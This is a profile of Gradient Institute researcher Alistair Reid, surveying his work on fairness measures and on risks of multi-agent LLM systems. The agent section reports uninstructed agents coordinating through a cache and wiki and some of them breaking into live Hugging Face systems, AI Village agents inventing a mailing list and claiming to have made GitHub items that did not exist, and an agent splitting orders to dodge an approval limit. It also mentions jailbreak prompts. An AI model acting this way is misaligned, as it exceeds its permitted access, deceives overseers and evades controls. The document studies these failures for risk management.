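# Alistair Reid of Gradient Institute on managing the risks of language models and AI agents

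## Alistair Reid, Gradient Institute and the ideas behind the reports

Alistair Reid is a machine learning engineer who studies how AI systems fail and how organisations can catch those failures early. He is Head of Research Engineering at Gradient Institute, though some descriptions still list him as a senior research engineer. The institute is a nonprofit research body in Sydney that advises governments and companies on responsible AI. His earlier work there was mostly on bias in automated decisions. More recently, he was the first-named author of two reports, both paid for by the Australian government, on AI agents and what can go wrong when several of them interact. AI agents are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks over many steps.

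### From unmanned aircraft to automated decisions

Reid came to AI through aeronautics. According to his Gradient Institute staff profile, *Alistair Reid*, he earned a double degree in engineering and science from the University of Sydney in 2007, with the university medal in aeronautical engineering, and wrote his undergraduate thesis on flight control using neural networks. He finished a doctorate in 2011 with the Australian Centre for Field Robotics, where he used machine learning to enhance images from unmanned aircraft. The centre's project page, *UAV Surveillance Systems for the Management of Woody Weeds*, lists a 2010 paper on low-cost aerial mapping that Reid co-wrote.

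By 2013 Reid had turned to inferring what lies underground from measurements such as gravity readings. He was first-named author on *Bayesian Joint Inversions for the Exploration of Earth Resources*, written with Simon O'Callaghan and others. A year later he was at NICTA, then a national research centre for information technology, applying the same idea to geothermal drilling. Holes several kilometres deep are expensive, and many different arrangements of rock can produce the same readings at the surface. *Distributed Bayesian Geophysical Inversions* (McCalman, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2014), on which Reid was an equal contributor, describes a program that weighed each candidate structure by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it predicted the readings. The program produced a range of possible structures with probabilities attached instead of a single best guess, so someone deciding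 where to drill could see how uncertain the picture was. How much anyone may conclude from indirect measurements is also a central question of the 2025 agent report, which applies it to software.

Reid also worked on demographic forecasting and education. At Gradient he has trained staff, audited high-risk AI systems and helped to write governance frameworks, for government and for organisations in banking, sales and recruitment. Nearly all his published work there has co-authors, and the ideas in it belong to the group. The main pieces are:

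- 2020: two papers on fairness in systems that predict a number, *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (with Daniel Steinberg and Simon O'Callaghan) and *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information* (with Steinberg, O'Callaghan, Finnian Lattimore, Lachlan McCalman and Tiberio Caetano).
- 2020: a technical paper on algorithmic bias for the Australian Human Rights Commission, with Lattimore, O'Callaghan, Zoe Paleologos, Edward Santow, Holli Sargeant and Andrew Thomsen.
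- 2023: *Implementing Australia's AI ethics principles*, a guide to responsible practices, with O'Callaghan and Yaya Lu.
- July 2025: *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, with O'Callaghan, Liam Carroll and Caetano.
- August 2026: *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, with O'Callaghan, Dustin Venini, Carroll and Caetano.

### Gradient Institute and its money

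Accounts differ on whether Gradient began in 2018 or 2019. At the launch, CSIRO's *Gradient Institute to create ethically aware Artificial Intelligence* described the insurer IAG as lead partner, alongside the University of Sydney and Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency CSIRO. All three funded the institute in its early years, according to MINT Lab's *Gradient Institute*. Gradient is a registered charity, has no shareholders and sells no AI products.

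Gradient Institute sells advice and takes grants. IAG has given it substantial grants since the start, according to Gradient's *2025 Impact Report*, and Google's philanthropic arm has paid for training programmes for charities and the public. It also receives smaller gifts. In 2023 the technology studio Cadent paid for a three-month student project on AI safety, according to Scoop's *Gradient Institute Receives Donation From Cadent For AI Safety Research* (2023). Gradient has worked with the Commonwealth Bank, IAG, the New South Wales government and the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources, among others. It is very close to the federal department, and claims to have shaped 80% of the department's AI guides for industry between 2019 and 2025. A footnote in the PDF edition of the *2025 Impact Report* defines "shaped" as co-written or influenced, so Gradient's part in those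 guides could have been large or small.

The same department backed both agent reports. The title page of the 2025 report describes the government's role as support, but the department's own page, *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), says more plainly that it commissioned the report. The department also funded the 2026 report, but Gradient owns the copyright, and Reid and colleagues declare that the framework, analysis and conclusions are their own. The Commonwealth does not guarantee that the contents are accurate or commit itself to any course of action, so the government's logo on the cover does not make the report a statement of government policy. The funding also does not show that officials steered the findings. The 2026 report makes no policy recommendations, which is convenient for a government client, but nothing in it indicates that the department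 asked for that limit.

Gradient's own position is perhaps a better reason for caution. From July 2023 it campaigned for an Australian AI Safety Institute, with four formal submissions and a presentation to the department. The government announced one in November 2025, with $30 million over four years, and the new body then released the 2026 report as its first publication. Gradient also planned to expand its work checking other organisations' agent systems, so it has some interest in agent risk being large. Outside readers commented on the 2025 draft, including staff of the UK AI Security Institute and two universities, but others came from IAG, the Commonwealth Bank and Data61, which are or have been Gradient's funders or clients. None of this makes any particular finding wrong, but it is a reason to judge the findings on their evidence rather than on the names in the acknowledgements.

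### What an agent is

When an office hires an accountant, somebody has to file the contract, order a laptop, open accounts and set up the salary. Reid and his co-authors use a similar case in the 2025 report, in which a human resources (HR) agent has to coordinate with agents in IT and finance.

Each agent is built around a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Other software turns the model's output into actions. The HR agent works in a loop of three steps. It *plans* to order a laptop because the accountant needs one. It *acts* by sending the order to the purchasing system. It *observes* the reply, which is that laptops are out of stock. Then it repeats the loop, and might plan to borrow a machine from another team. In the 2026 report, the *harness* is the software that runs this loop, and the *scaffold* is the extra software that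 gives the model tools, memory and access to services. The harness may also limit the agent's autonomy by pausing the loop at set points until a person approves the next action.

Reid and colleagues use words like "plan" as shorthand in the 2025 report. They explain that an agent plans in the sense that it produces output people would associate with planning if it came from a human. They don't claim that anything like human thought lies behind it.

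The office could also automate the job with a fixed workflow of language-model calls. The first call extracts the name and start date from the contract, the second drafts the welcome email, and a script then opens the accounts, all in an order set by a programmer. If laptops run out, the workflow halts or carries on regardless, because no step can revise the plan. The agent can handle more varied situations but is usually harder to predict and explain. The 2026 report uses the loop to separate agents from workflows, so a system without one is not an agent, however many language models it contains. (Chess engines and self-driving cars also have such loops, but both reports cover only agents built on language models.) Whether a system has a loop is a poor guide to its safety, though. If the first call in the workflow extracts the wrong date, every later step inherits the error, and Reid and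 colleagues note that workflows suffer from error cascades much as agents do.

### When several agents become one system

In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues count agents as a multi-agent system only if they can affect what the others do or know, so two agents that merely share a building don't qualify. The influence can pass through almost any channel, such as a message, a call from one program to another, or a spreadsheet that both can edit. If the HR agent enters a start date in a shared calendar and the IT agent acts on it, the two are linked, whether or not anyone intended it. Several running copies of one design also count as several agents, because each has its own context.

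Reid and his co-authors asked people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups about their systems, and found that as of mid-2026 organisations had plenty of agents but rarely connected them deliberately across business functions. When a customer-service system did pass a query from one agent to another, it often handed over the whole context and kept only one agent active at a time, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Coding tools were an exception, because some already start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. The findings come from a selection of firms rather than a survey, so they can't be used to estimate how common coordinated agents are, but they suggest that much of the 2025 and 2026 analysis prepares for systems that most organisations had not yet deliberately built.

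Agents can also start working together without anyone planning it. On its home page, *Science-based clarity in an uncertain AI landscape*, Gradient describes agents in training and testing at leading AI labs that were each meant to work alone but found one another through channels such as a software cache and a disused wiki. In the largest case, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them went on to break into live systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to work together. An office with several agents and some shared files would therefore do well to check what connects them, even if it never intended them to interact.

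### Failure modes, risks and the ISO 31000 steps

If the HR agent sends the message "starts 03/04", the IT agent reads it as 3 April, which is correct in Australia. The finance agent works with American payroll software and reads it as 4 March, so the first salary goes out a month early.

Two agents reading one message differently is a *failure mode*, a specific way the system can fail. Assessing the *risk* also requires considering how likely the failure is and how severe its consequences would be. In payroll, the mix-up is a nuisance. If the same date decides when someone gains access to customers' bank accounts, it may be a security breach, and the office would reasonably spend far more on preventing it.

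The 2025 report takes its order of work from ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management. The standard separates finding and measuring a risk from deciding what to do about it:

| Step | Question | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | What could happen? | Agents may read one start date in two ways |
| Analysis | What can we measure about likelihood and impact? | Run 500 invented hires and count the mismatches |
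| Evaluation | Is this risk acceptable, or does it need treatment? | Decide whether one wrong payment in 500 is tolerable |
| Treatment | What should we change? | Replace free text with a date field that software checks |

The word "evaluation" can mislead here. AI researchers use it for testing what a model can do, which would fall under analysis in the ISO scheme. In risk management, it means the decision that comes after the measurements.

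In the 2025 report, Reid and colleagues stop partway through risk analysis. Their summary of the standard puts both impact and likelihood under analysis, but they leave out severity and all the later steps because these depend too much on the particular organisation and its appetite for risk. An office that followed the report exactly would learn something about how often its agents confuse dates, but would still have to work out how much harm a confused date does. That division of labour is defensible, since no outside author knows the office's payroll, but it leaves a large part of the judgement to the reader. The 2026 report goes on to treatment and offers a range of possible controls without prescribing any.

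### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Both reports claim that a system of agents can be unsafe even when each agent is safe on its own. In the office, the HR agent can pass every test of whether it writes correct dates, and the finance agent can pass every test of whether it pays people on the date it reads. The mistake happens in the handoff between them, so a tester who examines one agent at a time will miss it.

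Taken strictly, the claim is modest. A single case like this one is enough to establish it, but does not show that several agents are usually worse than one. Reid and colleagues concede in a footnote that several agents can do better, for instance when they vote on an answer and so cancel out individual errors. A single example is not enough to support their larger claim, that multi-agent systems transform the risks an organisation faces, which needs evidence about how often such failures occur and how bad they are.

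The department also wavers on how new these failures are. In its summary page, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), it writes that none of the failure modes is entirely new, and a little further down that entirely new types of failure emerge when agents interact. The statements can both be true if they make different comparisons. A lone agent cannot misread a colleague's message, so the problem is new to someone used to testing single agents, though it is familiar to anyone who has worked in an office.

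Reid makes that second comparison himself. In the press release for the 2025 report, which KBI.Media published as *Research Identifies Emerging Risks When Businesses Deploy Multiple AI Agents* (2025), he compared agents to a team and said that "reliable multi-agent AI systems need more than individually competent AI agents". He used "reliable" and "competent" rather than the slogan's "safe", which fits the 2025 report's focus on agents that make mistakes. The report largely sets aside agents that deceive.

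The comparison is useful because organisations already know a lot about managing imperfect people. They limit what each role may do, keep records, and do not let the same person request a payment and approve it. Reid and colleagues argue in the 2026 report that much of this carries over to agents. Some of it does not, because agents can pass an error along faster than a supervisor can step in, and the threat of dismissal does not deter them. Agents are also often copies of one another. If a finance clerk misreads a date, a colleague would probably read it correctly, whereas forty agents running from one specification may all misread it in the same way.

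## Testing automated decisions for bias, and guidance on ethics and language models

When one model scores every applicant for a service, it can repeat the same mistake, such as underrating women, thousands of times. In a 2020 technical paper for the Australian Human Rights Commission, Reid and his co-authors looked for errors of this kind.

### A simulated electricity retailer

*Using artificial intelligence to make decisions* (Lattimore, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2020) describes a fictional electricity retailer that offers its cheaper contracts only to people it expects to be profitable. Gradient led the technical work. For each of five scenarios, it generated customer records, usually 10,000, and trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted facts about a person and turns the total into a probability. The retailer made an offer to anyone whose predicted chance of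 being profitable was above a threshold. Using invented customers protected privacy and made it possible to study each bias separately, which is hard with real records because they often contain several biases at once.

The team compared groups in three ways. *Selection parity* compares the share of each group that gets an offer. *Equal opportunity* makes the same comparison only among people who would be profitable. *Precision parity* compares the share of people with offers in each group who turn out to be profitable. The table gives the first two measures for each disadvantaged group relative to everyone else, before and after a fix, along with the model's accuracy for that group.

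| Group | Source of the gap | Fix | Selected | Selected, if profitable | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people | Lower average incomes in society | Lower threshold for the group | −25% → −2% | −4% → +5% | 87% → 79% |
| Women | Outdated records | Retrain on current records | −16% → −1% | −13% → 0 | 88% → 93% |
| South-east Asian Australians | Staff prejudice that distorts payment records | Remove the distortion | −10% → −1% | −1% → 0 | 93% → 94% |
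| Under-25s | Under 1% of training records | Add 900 records | +23% → not reported | −9% → not reported | 87% → 90% |
| Under-25s | Model has no information about age | Restore age | −18% → +5% | −9% → +6% | 91% → 94% |

(It is unclear from the paper's chart descriptions whether the gaps are percentage points or relative differences, so they are best read against one another.)

Only the first fix made the model less accurate. The data and model in that scenario were sound, but the group had lower incomes, and income affected profitability. Lowering the threshold nearly closed the gap in offers, but the people selected from the group were then profitable 23% less often than other selected customers, compared with 8% less often before. The retailer would probably have to write off some of their debts. In the other four scenarios, the model was making avoidable mistakes about people, so correcting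 those mistakes helped the customers and usually the retailer too. However, collecting new records for the fixes costs money and intrudes on people's privacy.

The third scenario is the most worrying for auditors. Call-centre staff are less willing to give south-east Asian customers extra time to pay, so those customers collect more late fees and look less profitable than they are. The model then selects them 10% less often, yet equal opportunity and precision parity each show a gap of only 1%. Both measures use the same distorted records to determine which customers are profitable, so an auditor who relied on them would pass the model. The gap in offers is a clue, but a real difference in income could also produce one, so someone has to find out how staff treat callers.

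### Does it help to delete the protected attribute?

Many businesses try to avoid discrimination by deleting the *protected attribute*, a trait such as sex, age or race on which the law restricts discrimination. Reid and O'Callaghan questioned this remedy in an earlier explainer, *Ignorance isn't bliss*, pointing out that a model lacks the wider knowledge needed to separate bias from legitimate selection.

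In the scenario with outdated records, deleting sex led the model to put a negative weight on browsing history, because some websites are more popular with women. The gap in offers shrank from 16% to 10%, much less than it did with fresh records. In the last scenario, deleting age and everything correlated with it caused the problem. Income was a strong predictor of profitability for older customers and a weaker one for younger customers, and the model could no longer treat the two groups differently. Lattimore and colleagues concluded that deletion is rarely an effective way to reduce unfairness.

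That conclusion is a little stronger than their results, since deletion did remove more than a third of the gap in offers to women. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) argues instead that leaving out protected attributes need not hurt accuracy and can make outcomes more equal. It singles out logistic regression, the model used in the Commission's simulation, as one that can easily widen disparities when it has the attribute. However, the paper judges fairness by selection rates, so part of the disagreement may be about which measure matters. A retailer would do best to build the model with and without protected attributes and compare the two versions.

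Australian law covers both direct discrimination, which is treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, and indirect discrimination, where an unreasonable rule applies to everyone but disadvantages one group. A model that marks people down for their browsing history could therefore be unlawful even if it has no record of anyone's sex. The law doesn't ban using the attribute outright, because the Sex Discrimination Act and the Age Discrimination Act have exemptions for measures that reduce a disadvantage, and such measures may need it. Lattimore and colleagues found a risk of unlawful discrimination in all five scenarios but did not establish a definite breach in any, since that would take a detailed analysis of the facts. A customer who wanted to sue would have to know how the retailer reached its decision, and few would know that. Turning people away because they are poor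 is mostly outside these laws, as socio-economic status is not expressly a protected attribute.

### Three tests that can conflict

The Commission's three measures are simplified versions of three general tests. Let *S* be the model's score or decision, *A* the protected attribute and *Y* the true outcome, which here is whether the customer is profitable.

- *Independence*: the score is unrelated to the attribute. Selection parity is the version for yes-or-no decisions.
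- *Separation*: among people with the same true outcome, the score is unrelated to the attribute. Equal opportunity checks this for profitable customers only.
- *Sufficiency*: among people with the same score, the true outcome is unrelated to the attribute. Precision parity checks this for selected customers only.

A retailer often can't satisfy all three, though each sounds reasonable. Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, with 60 profitable customers in A and 30 in B. A perfect selector makes offers to those 90 people. A second selector makes offers to the best 45 people in each group. A third chooses 80% of the profitable customers and 20% of the unprofitable ones in each group.

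| | Perfect selector | Best 45 from each | Same error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers, A and B | 60 and 30 | 45 and 45 | 56 and 38 |
| Profitable people who get an offer | 60 of 60; 30 of 30 | 45 of 60; 30 of 30 | 48 of 60; 24 of 30 |
| Share of offers that go to profitable people | 100%; 100% | 100%; 67% | 86%; 63% |
| Tests met | Separation and sufficiency | Independence | Separation |

The perfect selector chooses every profitable customer and nobody else, but people in A are twice as likely to get an offer. Picking 45 from each group equalises the rates, but it turns away 15 profitable people in A and accepts 15 unprofitable people in B. The third column is more realistic because no real selector is perfect. Even with identical error rates, an offer in B is less likely to go to a profitable customer than one in A, because B has fewer of them.

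Calculation can't settle which column is fairest. If B has fewer profitable customers because of past discrimination, the perfect selector extends that disadvantage to the price of electricity, which everyone needs. But the 15 people in A who lose their offers did nothing to cause that disadvantage and might reasonably object. The effect on the 15 extra people in B also matters. A cheaper contract probably helps them, but if the product were a loan they couldn't repay, equal access could leave them worse off. A technician can work out the numbers in the table, but someone accountable for the decision should choose between the policies.

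### From yes-or-no decisions to prices

Counting offers works when the decision is yes or no, but not when a company sets a price or a credit limit, because few customers get exactly the same number. An auditor would have to estimate the distribution of prices or limits in each group and, to test for separation, at every level of the true outcome within each group.

Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, turned the question around. They asked how well a second model, a classifier, could guess a person's group from the score. If prices are unrelated to sex, knowing someone's price is no help in guessing their sex. Bayes' theorem makes the two questions equivalent. For groups 0 and 1, independence holds when this ratio is 1 at every score:

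$$r_{\text{ind}}=\frac{P(S\mid A=1)}{P(S\mid A=0)}=\frac{P(A=1\mid S)}{P(A=0\mid S)}\cdot\frac{P(A=0)}{P(A=1)}$$

The right-hand side contains only probabilities of belonging to a group, which ordinary classifiers can estimate. Write $\rho(1\mid s)$ for the classifier's probability that a person with score $s$ is in group 1, and $n_0$, $n_1$ and $n$ for the sizes of the two groups and the total. The estimate is an average over everyone:

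$$\hat r_{\text{ind}}=\frac{n_0}{n_1}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\rho(1\mid s_i)}{1-\rho(1\mid s_i)}$$

Separation compares a classifier that has both the outcome and the score with one that has only the outcome:

$$\hat r_{\text{sep}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\rho(1\mid y_i,s_i)}{1-\rho(1\mid y_i,s_i)}\cdot\frac{1-\rho(1\mid y_i)}{\rho(1\mid y_i)}$$

For sufficiency, $\hat r_{\text{suf}}$, the score $s_i$ replaces the outcome $y_i$ in the last fraction. Separation fails if the score helps predict a person's group when the true outcome is already known, and sufficiency fails if the outcome helps predict the group when the score is already known.

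These ratios have awkward properties. One person whose group is nearly certain can dominate the sum, and there is no obvious value for "as unfair as possible". Steinberg and colleagues therefore offered a second set of measures based on mutual information, written $I$, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Dividing by the uncertainty about the group, $H$, puts the result on a scale from 0 (fair by that test) to 1 (maximally unfair):

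$$\tilde I_{\text{ind}}=\frac{I[S;A]}{H[A]},\qquad \tilde I_{\text{sep}}=\frac{I[S;A\mid Y]}{H[A\mid Y]},\qquad \tilde I_{\text{suf}}=\frac{I[Y;A\mid S]}{H[A\mid S]}$$

The same classifiers supply the estimates. For independence,

$$I[S;A]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\rho(a_i\mid s_i)}{n_{a_i}/n}$$

where $a_i$ is person $i$'s group and $n_{a_i}$ is its size. If the classifier can do no better than quote each group's share of the population, every term is log 1 and the total is zero. This version also handles more than two groups.

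Steinberg and colleagues first tested the measures on 1,000 invented cases. With fair predictions, the mutual information scores were all about zero. When they shifted one group's predictions, independence rose to 0.27, separation to 0.89 and sufficiency to 0.85. When they shifted one group's true outcomes instead, separation rose to 0.84 and sufficiency to 0.90, but independence stayed near zero, so an auditor with access only to the predictions would have missed the problem. When they made one group's predictions more scattered than the other's, all three measures rose (to 0.08, 0.32 and 0.26), whereas simpler tests that compare averages can miss this difference.

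They then used real data on violent crime in 1,994 American communities, treating majority-Black communities as the protected group. A linear model trained mainly for accuracy came close to meeting sufficiency but failed separation and independence. Among communities with the same recorded crime rate, it predicted more crime in majority-Black ones. As the researchers gradually increased a penalty for that kind of error, separation and independence improved, but overall error grew and the model failed sufficiency. This is the same conflict as in the two-group example, but in a system that predicts numbers.

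The experiment also exposed a flaw in the ratio for separation. Unfairness in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the ratio indicated a fair model sooner than the mutual information measure did. An auditor should therefore prefer the mutual information version.

Both versions need only the predictions, the outcomes and the protected attribute, so an auditor can apply them to a vendor's secret model or to decisions made by hand. But the results depend heavily on the classifier. If it can't predict people's group from the score, the scores may be fair or the classifier may be poor. For independence, a result that shows bias is therefore more informative than one that shows none. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (2025) examines how the choice of classifier changes the result.

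Steinberg and colleagues left building the measures into training for later work. *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (2021) describes a 2020 regression model by Steinberg and others that does this using a penalty proportional to mutual information. According to the paper, the model came without a working implementation.

### From principles to practice

Three years later Reid was first author of a guide for businesses that wanted to apply the government's eight voluntary AI ethics principles. In *Implementing Australia's AI Ethics Principles*, Reid, O'Callaghan and Lu (2023) matched the principles with 26 practices and said who should carry out each one. They wrote the guide for the National AI Centre, which CSIRO then coordinated. Businesses clearly needed it. According to CSIRO's *New report to help business implement responsible AI* (2023), 82% of businesses in a recent survey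 believed they were already practising AI responsibly, but their practices often fell short of that belief.

Under the *fairness* principle, AI systems should be inclusive and should not discriminate unfairly. At the electricity retailer, the system owner, who sets the model's objectives, would first ask customers and specialists whom a refusal harms and how. Developers would then choose a measure that matches the harm and show the owner the trade-offs of each option. The owner might tell them to maximise profit while keeping the gap in offers below a set limit. To meet that limit, developers can alter the training data, the training objective or the final decisions. If the retailer bought its model from a vendor, it may be able to alter only the final decisions, but it remains accountable for the results.

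Reid and colleagues say that balancing such objectives takes ethical rather than technical judgement. They also note that most guidance in 2023 was about yes-or-no decisions, with little for systems that predict numbers. Reid had helped to publish measures for those systems in 2020. A company that has avoided recording protected attributes also can't easily test for bias. They suggest that it collect a separate dataset, used only for testing, from people who agree to take part and receive compensation.

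*Contestability* means that people whom a system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge it. The retailer would first decide, with legal advice, whether a refusal counts as significant. It would then tell refused customers which data led to the decision, and give a staff member the power to overturn it. If mistakes are likely to be common, it could show people the result before acting on it. Customers' challenges could reveal some of the problems that the statistical tests miss. For example, a customer might say "I paid late because your staff refused me an extension", which is evidence that was missing from the biased records in the Commission's third scenario.

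The guide catalogues practices and tools, so a company can use it to decide where to start but not to estimate how much any practice reduces harm. Its software lists are also dated. CSIRO's *Responsible AI Network resources archive* now lists it beside ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from late 2023 for managing AI across a whole organisation. The APS Academy, which trains federal public servants, names it as a source for a later set of government practices. Agencies can apply those practices more lightly to low-risk uses. For businesses, the government followed the guide with a Voluntary AI Safety Standard in 2024 and the shorter Guidance for AI Adoption in 2025.

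### Language models in the 2023 guide

None of Reid's main publications at Gradient is a guide to using a single language model. Before the agent reports, his advice on language models was scattered through the 2023 guide, which came out a few months after GPT-4. Reid and colleagues warned that people who used a chatbot instead of a search engine might trust wrong answers, and that ChatGPT invented facts and references. They noted that users could get around chatbots' restrictions with "jailbreak" prompts, and that automatic checks on generated text were still immature. These remarks describe the models of mid-2023 and are of little use for judging current ones.

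They noted in passing that their tools for reducing bias work only on tasks framed as sorting people into categories or predicting a number, and this point has held up better. If the retailer had a language model write its refusal letters, the letters might be colder to some groups than to others, but there would be no scores to compare or threshold to lower. The retailer would first have to decide what to measure, such as whether each letter mentions help for people struggling to pay.

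## Analysing how agents inside one organisation can fail together

When agents write to one another in plain text, a company has no scores to check, just as the retailer had none for its refusal letters. In the July 2025 report, Reid and colleagues suggest what such a company could measure, assuming that it controls all the agents. They advise it to match its system to a typical arrangement of agents and identify the failures that the arrangement makes likely. The company then works out what each test could show, and tests in stages that gradually give the agents more real work.

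### Matching the system to a setting

| Setting | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does the whole task | Booking travel | Poor decisions, misused tools |
| Central orchestrator | One agent splits up the task, assigns the parts to specialists and combines the results | Research pipeline | The specialists rarely see the whole task, so the orchestrator's mistakes affect everything |
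| Collaborative swarm | Agents discuss a shared problem with none in charge | Diagnosing an infrastructure fault | Agents reinforce one another's errors |
| Distributed task force | Each agent has its own lasting job and contacts others when necessary | HR, IT and finance agents | Departments have competing goals and share resources |

The office that hired an accountant has a task force. To work out which setting its own system resembles, a company would ask which agents can contact each other, whether they share a goal, and whether they remember earlier work. Many real systems will resemble more than one setting.

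Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes. A single agent is exposed only to the first, unreliability, while the other three settings are exposed to all six, and more so as they become more complex. Matching failure modes to settings therefore helps a company decide where to look first but doesn't rule much out, and Reid and colleagues give no failure counts to support the match. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) provides some support. It describes how groups of agents estimating probabilities failed differently depending on how they were arranged. Agents that critiqued one another dropped a correct minority view, whereas agents in a sequential pipeline gave a confident answer without checking the evidence from earlier stages. The paper concludes that predicting failures from a system's design looks feasible, but a few case studies can't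 show how reliable such predictions would be.

### Errors and misunderstandings that spread

Reid and colleagues illustrate *cascading reliability failures* with an invented manufacturer that uses four agents. The forecasting agent is good at predicting seasonal demand, but it misreads 10.5K units as 105K on a bar chart in a sales report. The procurement agent places rush orders for material for 105,000 units. The planning agent sees the forecast and the incoming material, moves workers off other products and books overtime. The logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states. By the time managers notice, the company has committed millions.

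The error starts because language models have uneven skills, so an agent that handles complex market data may still misread a simple chart. It spreads because agents tend to accept each other's output, whereas a human buyer would probably question a tenfold jump. The manufacturer is fictional, but the 2026 report by Reid and colleagues cites a study by Barrak of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Testing agents individually is therefore still worthwhile, especially the first one in the chain.

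The office's mix-up over "03/04" was an *inter-agent communication failure*. In another invented case, an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is out of immediate danger but can't yet carry a full load. The agent writing public announcements takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second, worse blackout.

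Misunderstandings between agents seem to be common. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 annotated records of runs from seven popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They identified 14 kinds of failure by closely studying 150 records, and their annotators agreed well (κ = 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Reid and colleagues note in the 2026 report that roughly one in three failures involved miscoordination, such as withholding information or not asking for clarification. The rest came from flaws in the system's design or poor checking of results.

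That figure is a share of failures, not of all runs, so a company can't use it to estimate how often its own agents will misunderstand one another. The categories also overlap, and *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because the causes often interact.

### Shared blind spots and conformity

Suppose five fraud-detection agents all approve a fraudulent payment. If they run on the same base model, each may have missed the fraud independently. Reid and colleagues call this *monoculture collapse*, and it results from the system's design. Alternatively, four of the agents might have caught the fraud alone but gave way when the fifth confidently approved the payment. This is *conformity bias*, which results from interaction between agents and is related to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with people at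 the expense of accuracy.

A tester can distinguish a shared blind spot from conformity by giving each agent the payment alone and then letting them confer. If they all miss the fraud alone, they share a blind spot. If they catch it alone but change their answers after conferring, they are conforming. Without the first step, five matching answers look like strong evidence when they may be little better than one.

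Buying models from different companies may reduce blind spots less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a dataset of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a dataset of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. (The 2026 report attributes the 60% figure to "over 350" models, but it comes from the smaller dataset.) Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

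These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often a second model would catch the first one's mistake. Open-ended work also allows many more wrong answers than a multiple-choice test. Still, the figures are a good reason to measure whether a company's agents make the same mistakes, rather than assume that models from different brands make different ones.

AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files, provides a real case of a false claim taking hold in a group. In 2025, four agents were organising an event in San Francisco. According to the *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which runs the experiment, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. All four agents then searched for the list for four days, two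 hours a day, although people repeatedly told them that it had never existed. Claude Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk.

The accounts differ on how this ended. AI Digest reports that the agents finally gave up, while Reid and colleagues write in the 2026 report that a person stepped in. Only the first version would mean that the group could correct itself, however slowly.

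The case fits none of the six failure modes neatly. It began with one agent's error, spread through a misunderstood request, and lasted because the agents kept treating the list as real. In 2026, Reid and colleagues put it under a new heading, *shared-understanding drift*, in which shared files and conventions gradually diverge from the facts. Agents' memories probably make this worse. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how agents in AI Village summarise their past work until only the conclusion is left, which the next agent assumes is true. Newer models still have the problem. Almost a year into the experiment, AI Digest recorded agents repeatedly reporting that they had created items on GitHub, a site for sharing code, when those items did not exist.

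### Poor predictions and conflicting goals

Agents can also fail to anticipate one another. Reid and colleagues call this *deficient theory of mind*, after the psychological term for working out what others know and want. In their example, a retailer's sales agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for retro game consoles. The stock agent orders heavily, assuming prices will stay the same, but the pricing agent raises them by 250%. Customers lose interest just as the consoles arrive. To look for this in advance, the retailer could have each agent write down what it expects the others to do and compare the predictions with what happens.

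In *mixed motive dynamics*, agents' goals conflict. For example, one agent has to keep products available, while another has to keep cash from being tied up in stock. The cash agent starts requiring approval for orders above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts. Much of the fault lies with whoever set the targets. Checking only those targets wouldn't reveal the problem, so the company also has to track overall profit. This is the only one of the six failures that could easily get worse with more capable agents, since a better agent would find more ways around the approval rule.

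### What a test can show

A company that has chosen which failures to look for still needs to know whether its tests can find them. Reid and colleagues organise this part of the work around *validity*, which is how far a test measures what the tester wants to measure and supports the conclusions that people draw from it. They use five kinds, shown here for the manufacturer:

| Kind of validity | Question | For the manufacturer |
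|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | Do the test charts vary in style, scale and image quality? |
| Criterion | Do the results match a trusted standard or real outcome? | Do agents that score well also make better forecasts at work? |
| Construct | Does the measure capture the ability in question? | Does reading a number correctly show that an agent would notice an absurd one? |
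| External | Do the results carry over to other conditions? | Will an agent that reads clean test files also cope with the company's real reports? |
| Consequential | What happens if people rely on a misleading test? | What would the company lose if it trusted a passing score and let the agents order freely? |

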